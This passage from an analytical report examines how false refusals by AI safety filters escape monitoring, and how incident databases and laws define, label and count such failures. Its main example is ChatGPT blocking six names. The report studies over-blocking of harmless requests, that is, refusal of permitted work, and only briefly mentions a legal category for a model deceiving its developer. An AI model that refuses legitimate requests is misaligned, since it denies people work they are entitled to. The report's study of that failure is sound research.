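The gap is probably due partly to how new the services were. Nearly half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The monitors were also less varied. Microsoft had about 26 different ones per 100 generative-AI incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services. Monitoring has very likely improved since early 2024, so the 38.3% may be too high for a mature product today.

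The figure may be too low in another respect, since it leaves out every fault that nobody reported. It is also weak evidence about filters in particular. Filter malfunctions, which include letting harmful content through and blocking harmless requests, made up 3.8% of the severe incidents. The researchers examined only severe incidents in this part of the study, and wrongly blocking a few hundred people a day would rarely count as one.

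False refusals are especially easy to miss in monitoring because the software appears to be working. Monitoring typically tracks crashes, delays and failed calls, but a refusal arrives quickly, uses little computing power and may carry the same status code as a good answer. A filter that suddenly blocks far too much could make the service look faster.

Counting refusals as failures would help only a little. One of Microsoft's monitors raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. If questions about political donations make up 0.1% of a chatbot's traffic and a faulty filter starts blocking all of them, the failure rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points and the alarm does not go off.

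Monitoring also doesn't show which blocks are wrong. A sudden rise in blocks might mean that a filter has broken or that more people are making harmful requests. User behavior gives few clues, because people who give up leave no further data, and those who reword the question and try again look like especially active customers.

The developer can track block rates separately for each subject, language and filter version, which would make the donation fault obvious. But more monitors produce more false alarms. If a developer checks 1,000 subjects every hour and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, engineers will get about 24 false alarms a day. At Microsoft, 11.0% of monitors' reports on generative-AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for its other services.

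User reports also have drawbacks. Microsoft's staff had to reassign 14.3% of the generative-AI incidents that people reported to another team, compared with 9.3% of those detected by monitors, whose alerts usually identify the affected service. Generative-AI incidents also took about 70% longer to resolve than others, which the researchers attribute partly to the difficulty of finding the cause. If support forms automatically attached the request ID, the model and the layer that acted, more complaints would go straight to the right team.

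Developers can also catch false refusals by sending requests known to be harmless through the live product all day. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Such tests quickly detect a block that affects one of the chosen requests, but they miss blocks on subjects that nobody included. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to detect some widely spread harms without reports from the people affected.

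The WinRed warning would have been difficult to report accurately because a donor who saw it had no reason to know that ActBlue links produced no warning, and might have assumed that ChatGPT was cautious about all donation sites. Someone had to try both to find the difference. A developer can automate that comparison by including pairs of similar sites, such as the two parties' fundraising platforms, in its regular tests and alerting an engineer when only one site in a pair gets a warning.

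## Recording and classifying the failure in incident databases

Someone may record a fault in a public database of AI incidents long before the developer explains it. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for such reports, including preventing repeat failures, discovering new risks and pricing insurance. Each database has its own definition of an incident, and most definitions fit wrongly blocked requests poorly.

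### Whether a wrong block counts

As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident. Existing definitions differ mainly in whether harm must have happened and how serious it must be.

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The harm can be fairly minor, such as an unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation. A product's failure to answer does not qualify, even if thousands of people complained, unless somebody suffered a consequence "beyond ordinary inconvenience".

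The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses news articles to record AI incidents and hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* requires an incident to lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

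The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository has a looser definition. Sidhu and colleagues report that it covers sudden disruptions, losses and crises that become public and cause or might cause harm. By September 2024 the repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, according to Agarwal and Nene's *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

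Laws set a much higher bar, because meeting it obliges a company to report. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main ones. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

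Companies will have two days to report an infrastructure failure, ten to report a death and 15 to report anything else. A separate 2025 California law on the most advanced models, SB 53, requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk; theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control over it that leads to death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted California's definition.

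The table applies these definitions to four failures. The AI Incident Database has a record of the failure involving the ChatGPT names, and the OECD's monitor has a record of the one involving the WinRed links. The other verdicts are judgements about how each definition would apply.

| Failure | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's blocked names | Incident (recorded) | Hazard at most | Probably | Unlikely | No |
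| ChatGPT's warnings about WinRed links | Only with evidence of harm | Incident (recorded), though "hazard" fits better | Probably | Unlikely | No |
| Fable 5's false positives | Only with evidence of harm | Hazard at most | Possibly | Unlikely | No |
| Grok's sexualised images | Incident | Incident | Yes | Possibly | Probably not |

The ChatGPT names case counts as an incident mainly because of how it affected the people with those names. Users who got an error message were only inconvenienced, but Jonathan Turley complained to The New York Times that ChatGPT had falsely accused academics and then "effectively erased" them, which is at least arguably damage to their reputations. The guide is nearly two years newer than the record, so the editors who accepted the case were working from an earlier version.

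The OECD's monitor uses GPT-4o mini to filter out events that look irrelevant, then GPT-4o to sort the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software's reasoning in the OECD entry on the WinRed links first describes the harm as "realized", but then explains only that the warnings "can disrupt political processes". Potential harm makes an event a hazard under the OECD's own definition. Evidence that donors had abandoned WinRed links, or had come to distrust the site, would make "incident" the right label.

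Fable 5's false positives annoyed many people, but the published complaints describe interrupted sessions and weaker answers, which fall below the AI Incident Database's threshold no matter how many there were. A single documented case of a blocked answer delaying a patient's treatment would probably qualify.

The Grok images harmed people, yet none of SB 53's four categories covers sexualised images, even when a chatbot makes millions of them. The EU definition fits better, since the images may breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. But the article that sets the EU deadlines covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and an image editor in a general chatbot may not be one.

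Both laws therefore mostly concern harmful requests that get through. A filter that misses a request for help with a weapon could contribute to a reportable disaster. A false positive would qualify only in an extreme case, such as when blocking an urgent medical question contributes to a death. Developers therefore have much more legal reason to track false negatives than false positives.

The AI Incident Database's rule on near-harms also leaves out much of what happens inside a stacked system. Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near-harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that swings dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near-harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually is not. By the same logic, the database would not record a case in which an input filter misses a harmful request but the output filter blocks the answer.

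The rule is sensible for a public database, which would otherwise fill up with successful blocks, but it excludes some of the best evidence of how often each layer fails. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely used equivalent. For now, successful blocks can be found only in the developer's own logs.

### What the labels describe

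Once a case is in the AI Incident Database, people or software can label it under any of three schemes.

| Scheme | Main subject | Main fields | Who assigns the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Causes and types of risk | Entity, intent, timing, risk domain | A language model |
| GMF | Technical causes | Goal, technology, technical failure | People with technical knowledge |
| CSET | Harms | Type of harm, who suffered it, circumstances | Human annotators |

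The MIT scheme comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that researchers have described. It has three causal labels for each case. "Entity" is whether the main cause was a human, an AI system or something else. "Intent" is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" is whether the problem arose before or after the product came into use.

MIT's other labels sort cases into seven domains, such as misinformation and misuse, which the current version divides into 24 subdomains. Subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", covers systems that do not perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions. It could include both a self-driving car that misses a pedestrian and a filter that blocks a class list.

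GMF stands for "Goals, Methods, and Failures". An annotator records what the system was for (face recognition, for example), what technology it used, and what went wrong technically, such as a bias in the training data. The annotator marks each answer "known" or "potential". These labels suit public reports because outsiders usually know what a product does but can only guess why it failed.

The third scheme comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists four elements of an AI harm under this scheme: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and behaviour by that system to which the harm can be linked directly. CSET divides harms into tangible ones, which people can observe and verify, and intangible ones, which have no material or physical effect. Some cases in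 the database do not meet this definition of AI harm.

Human annotators often cannot tell whether an incident harmed anyone. In an older version of the CSET labels on the AI Incident Database, annotators found harm in 41 of 100 incidents, labeled 15 as near misses, and marked the other 44 as unclear. They had less trouble with intent, and judged 72 of the incidents to be accidents.

Researchers disagree about whether MIT's domains describe harms or types of risk. Sidhu and colleagues group them with CSET's labels as descriptions of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) treats them as types of risk and adds a separate scale for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury and financial loss. Mylius seems right about at least 7.3, lack of robustness, because it describes how a system failed without identifying whom it hurt.

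No classification scheme covers the whole AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that 214 incidents had CSET labels. MIT's labels are on 988 incidents, because software can apply them much faster than people can.

### Incident 855

The AI Incident Database's Incident 855 covers all six names that stopped ChatGPT in late 2024. It is based on three news reports, from Ars Technica, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Its only labels are MIT's, which a language model assigned, and it has none from GMF or CSET.

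Its title is "Names Linked to Defamation Lawsuits Reportedly Spur Filtering Errors in ChatGPT's Name Recognition". "Lawsuits" is an overstatement, since Brian Hood only threatened to sue and none of the other five is known to have sued OpenAI. "Name Recognition" is also misleading, since the filter recognised every name on its list but could not tell one David Mayer from another.

According to the description, filters were "blocking prompts containing specific names", but Ars Technica describes a filter on the model's output. The mistake is understandable, because a name in the prompt was enough to end the chat. But an engineer who relied on the description would start by examining the wrong filter.

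The description also gives "post-training interventions" as the probable cause of the blocks. AI researchers normally use "post-training" for later stages of training the base model, but these blocks came from outside the model. It would be clearer to write that a filter on ChatGPT's answers stopped any reply containing one of six names.

Two other fields would be filled in differently under the current guide. The record dates the incident to 30 November 2024, but for a continuing problem Atherton and McGregor prefer the date when harm first occurred. Ars Technica first saw ChatGPT fail on Hood's name in mid-2023, so anyone who counts incidents by year will place this one a year late. The record also lists ChatGPT's users among those who deployed the system, although they had no control over the filter. Editors are free to leave old records unchanged, so such inconsistencies are likely to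 be common.

The four machine-made labels are harder to judge, because the six names did not all get onto the list in the same way.

| Machine-made label | The other five names | "David Mayer" |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | Fits partly | Fits |
| Entity: AI | Doubtful, since people probably chose the names | Plausible, if the tool that flagged the name used AI |
| Intent: intentional | Fits the blocks but perhaps not their side effects | Does not fit |
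| Timing: post-deployment | Fits | Fits |

Subdomain 7.3 is a reasonable choice, though not an obvious one. The filter was reliable in that it stopped the same names every time, but it lacked robustness because it also stopped harmless answers that its designers had presumably not considered. Subdomain 7.4, which covers a lack of transparency, would also fit because the error messages included no reason, but the software can assign only one subdomain.

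"AI" is probably the wrong entity label for most of the names. MIT uses it for risks that arise from the system's own decisions or actions, and "human" for risks that arise from what people did, such as choosing poor training data. An employee apparently added Jonathan Zittrain's name to the list after a spot-check, and employees could easily have added Hood, Turley, David Faber and Guido Scorza by hand.

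"Intentional", as MIT uses the term, fits a block that OpenAI chose to impose and does not imply malice. OpenAI wanted to keep the names out of answers, even if it did not want to ruin a teacher's class list. The "David Mayer" block is different because OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake. One of the three reports attached to the record, from The Wall Street Journal, also quoted Celia Lam, a media scholar at the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, who doubted there was "any intentionality" behind the case.

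Together, the labels "AI" and "intentional" could suggest that ChatGPT itself decided to hide these people. This pairing is fairly common. The AI Incident Database lists 416 incidents labeled "intentional", but only 289 whose entity is "human" or "other", so at least 127 incidents, or 13% of those with MIT labels, must combine "AI" with "intentional".

One set of labels cannot describe both a deliberate block and an accidental one. An editor could explain the difference in a note, which would help people who read the record but not those who only count labels. It would be better to give "David Mayer" a separate record and link the two records. The guide supports this when two events have meaningfully different mechanisms. The argument for a single record is that the same filter probably stopped ChatGPT for all the names, and the public discovered most of them in the same week.

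The next table lists proposed GMF and CSET labels for the case. They are written in plain words rather than official terms, and the database has not adopted them.

| Field | Suggested label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GMF goal | Known: answer questions, and keep certain people's names out of the answers | OpenAI's explanation to Zittrain |
| GMF technology | Known: a language model with a filter on its answers. Potential: exact matching of characters | News reports and users' tests |
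| GMF technical failure | Known: a tool wrongly flagged "David Mayer". Potential: the filter could not distinguish people with the same name | OpenAI's statement; the filter's behaviour |
| CSET tangible harm | None documented | The three news reports |
| CSET intangible harm | Possible damage to the reputation of named people | Turley's complaint |

Neither scheme fits the case well. GMF's categories mostly describe machine-learning methods, but a filter based on a list of names involves no learning. CSET requires a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system, and a strict annotator might regard the filter as ordinary software. The AI Incident Database avoids this problem by defining an AI system broadly enough to include its rules, databases and human operators.

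The editors linked Incident 855 to Incident 506, in which ChatGPT invented the accusation against Turley, and to Incident 507, in which it invented Hood's conviction. These links usefully connect the filter's faults to the base model's earlier ones, but the database labels the incidents only as similar. Readers have to work out that OpenAI probably blocked Hood's name in response to Incident 507, and that this fix then became part of Incident 855.

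A link meaning "caused by the response to" would make such chains searchable. It would also help people who build filters learn how often a repair for one failure causes another.

### How far to trust the machine's labels

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of machine labelling. The tracker is a set of charts based on the AI Incident Database's reports. Two people with backgrounds in AI research each labelled ten incidents, using only the original reports, and then resolved their disagreements. The researchers compared labels from eight language models with the agreed labels.

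The people often disagreed with each other. For ratings on a scale, the researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is

*κ* = 1 − *D*/*E*.

Here *D* is the average squared distance between two sets of ratings and *E* is the average expected by chance. Because distances are squared, a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. The two reviewers' agreement was 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act but only 0.31 on the severity of harm, so their average squared distance on severity was 69% of what chance would produce.

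The models did best on MIT's causal labels, where all eight easily exceeded the agreement between the two people. On subdomains such as 7.3, the weaker models fell short by about one incident in ten. The EU risk levels were the hardest, and four models agreed with the human labels less often than chance would predict. After the instructions were clarified, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five sets of labels.

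That result is less impressive than it sounds because the rate at which the two reviewers agree understates how often each one matches the final labels. Suppose they agree on six incidents out of ten and settle each of the other four in favour of one of them. On average, each reviewer then matches the final labels on eight incidents. A model that matches seven would beat the six on which the reviewers agreed but be less accurate than a typical reviewer.

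With only ten incidents, a model that labels eight correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The researchers also reported the improvement from their revised instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to revise them. They plan a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

Incident 855 illustrates the difference between agreement and accuracy. Its three causal labels belong to the group that was easiest for the models, yet two of them are doubtful. A person who skimmed the same news reports might well have chosen the same labels. The labels are also limited by the reports, which often leave out how a filter worked or who set it up.

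Readers can infer little from the pilot about the particular labels now on the AI Incident Database, because an older model may have produced them. Mylius introduced the labelling tool in April 2025, using the then-latest version of Claude Sonnet. Spot-checks at the time suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. The tool saves a short explanation of each decision, which readers can consult if they doubt a label.

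Labels of this quality are good enough for finding candidates in a search for past failures, but not for determining who or what caused any single failure.

### How common these failures are

Subdomain 7.3 is the largest in the AI Incident Database, with 253 of the 988 incidents that have MIT labels, or about 26%. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation come next with 193. Subdomain 7.3 also contains 97% of the 261 incidents in domain 7, which covers safety, failures and limitations. The label therefore does little to separate one kind of system failure from another, and nobody can use it to count filter failures.

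The 26% also covers only part of the database. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 incidents in its tracker. The 988 are probably mostly older cases, since the labelling began in 2025.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the proportion of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, though its written summary gives no percentages. The shares for fraud and false information have risen since 2022. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of all reported incidents.

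A falling share of robustness reports does not mean that AI systems fail less often. Suppose a database gains 100 reports in one year, 40 about robustness, and 300 three years later, 60 about robustness. The share falls from 40% to 20% even though the number of robustness reports rises by 50%. A wave of deepfake scams could produce this pattern without any change in the reliability of AI systems.

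The number of reports is not a failure rate either. It depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × failures per use × chance that a failure gets reported.

In the example, reports about robustness rose from 40 to 60. If people used AI twice as much and the chance of a failure being reported stayed the same, the failure rate fell by a quarter. If use stayed the same and a failure became half as likely to reach the database, the failure rate tripled. Nobody can tell from the reports alone which of these happened. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would need to know how much people used each system, which its developer knows, and what proportion of its failures reached the database, which probably nobody knows.

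Some failures are much more likely to be reported than others. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news are probably overrepresented. The case of the ChatGPT names fit nearly all of these categories, and two of the names belonged to law professors who could write about it. A filter that blocks harmless questions in Burmese could affect far more people without ever appearing in the news.

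False refusals and silent failures are particularly likely to be missing from incident databases. The AI Incident Database excludes most false refusals by design, and users rarely notice silent failures. The absence of a record is therefore very weak evidence that a system worked well.

The databases also count incidents differently. The OECD's monitor adds news articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to look like a new event. A story that develops over months, as the Grok case did, could therefore appear as several events. The AI Incident Database's editors try not to create a separate record for every image or victim in a campaign, so a single record can cover six blocked names or millions of images.

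### Fields that would help

These records would be much more useful to people who build stacked systems if they included the type of failure, the layer that failed, the version of that layer, and the number of people affected. The table gives these details for the four cases as far as public evidence allows.

| Case | Type of failure | Failing layer | Version or dates | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
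| ChatGPT names | Wrong block | Blocklist on answers (inferred) | Entries from early 2023; OpenAI had removed "David Mayer" by 3 December 2024 | Unknown |
| WinRed links | Wrong warning | Unknown | March 2026; version unknown | Unknown |
| Fable 5 biology questions | Wrong block, often with a fallback | Safety classifier and its written policy | Launch version, replaced on 7 August 2026 | Unknown |
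| Grok images | Wrong pass | Probably a missing rule for images of adults; unknown for children | From about 29 December 2025 | Unknown; about 3 million images (estimate) |

The type of failure is the easiest field to record, since a user can usually see it. It needs more than two values, because some failures neither block harmless content nor let harmful content through. A third value could cover wrong warnings, such as ChatGPT's warnings about WinRed links, and a fourth could cover answers that a layer made worse. With this field alone, a researcher could separate false positives from false negatives, which none of the MIT labels does.

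The field for the failing layer is the most valuable and the hardest to fill in. Outsiders worked out where the ChatGPT filter sat only because they could compare several ways of using the same model. GMF's division between "known" and "potential" would work well here, because a reporter could enter "output filter, potential" for the ChatGPT names case and leave the WinRed entry as "unknown", which is more informative than a confident guess.

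An incident record should give a version for each layer, or at least the dates between which the fault occurred, because a model's name is not enough to identify the version. Atherton and McGregor caution that a product may change substantially while keeping the same name, and a filter can change while the base model stays the same. Fable 5 had the same name before and after 7 August 2026 but very different biology filters.

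The number of people affected should include people who never used the product. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template focuses on users, but most of the victims in the Grok case were people in users' photographs. The template they propose has separate fields for users and non-users, and a reporter can mark each as known, estimated or unknown.

That template would improve on most existing records. It has fields for the model's name and version, its known safeguards, its interactions with other systems, and suspected causes. But its list of causes includes only a broad "system issue", which could mean a filter, a router or a bad connection between them. Adding a list of layers would be an easy fix.

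Nobody can fill in all of these fields on the first day. Sidhu and colleagues suggest an initial report, follow-ups and a final report, all under one identification number. For the ChatGPT names, the initial report could have recorded a mistaken block by an unknown layer. A follow-up on 3 December 2024 could have added OpenAI's admission about "David Mayer", and a later one could have included what the company told Zittrain. A final report would still need the date on which OpenAI removed the other five names.

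Adding fields to the report form makes more work for volunteers and editors, and a long form may discourage people from reporting. Only the type of failure and a rough date need to be compulsory. The developer has the logs and could supply the rest, although it may be reluctant to publish details that would help attackers find gaps in a filter. Naming the layer and its version reveals far less than publishing its threshold or its list of phrases.

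Even with better fields, an incident database would not be the right place for every false positive. If a filter blocks 10,000 harmless requests a day, a separate record of each would be useless even if the database accepted them. Developers could instead publish the share of flags that were wrong, broken down by subject, language and filter version, and the databases could record only the cases in which a wrong block did someone real harm.
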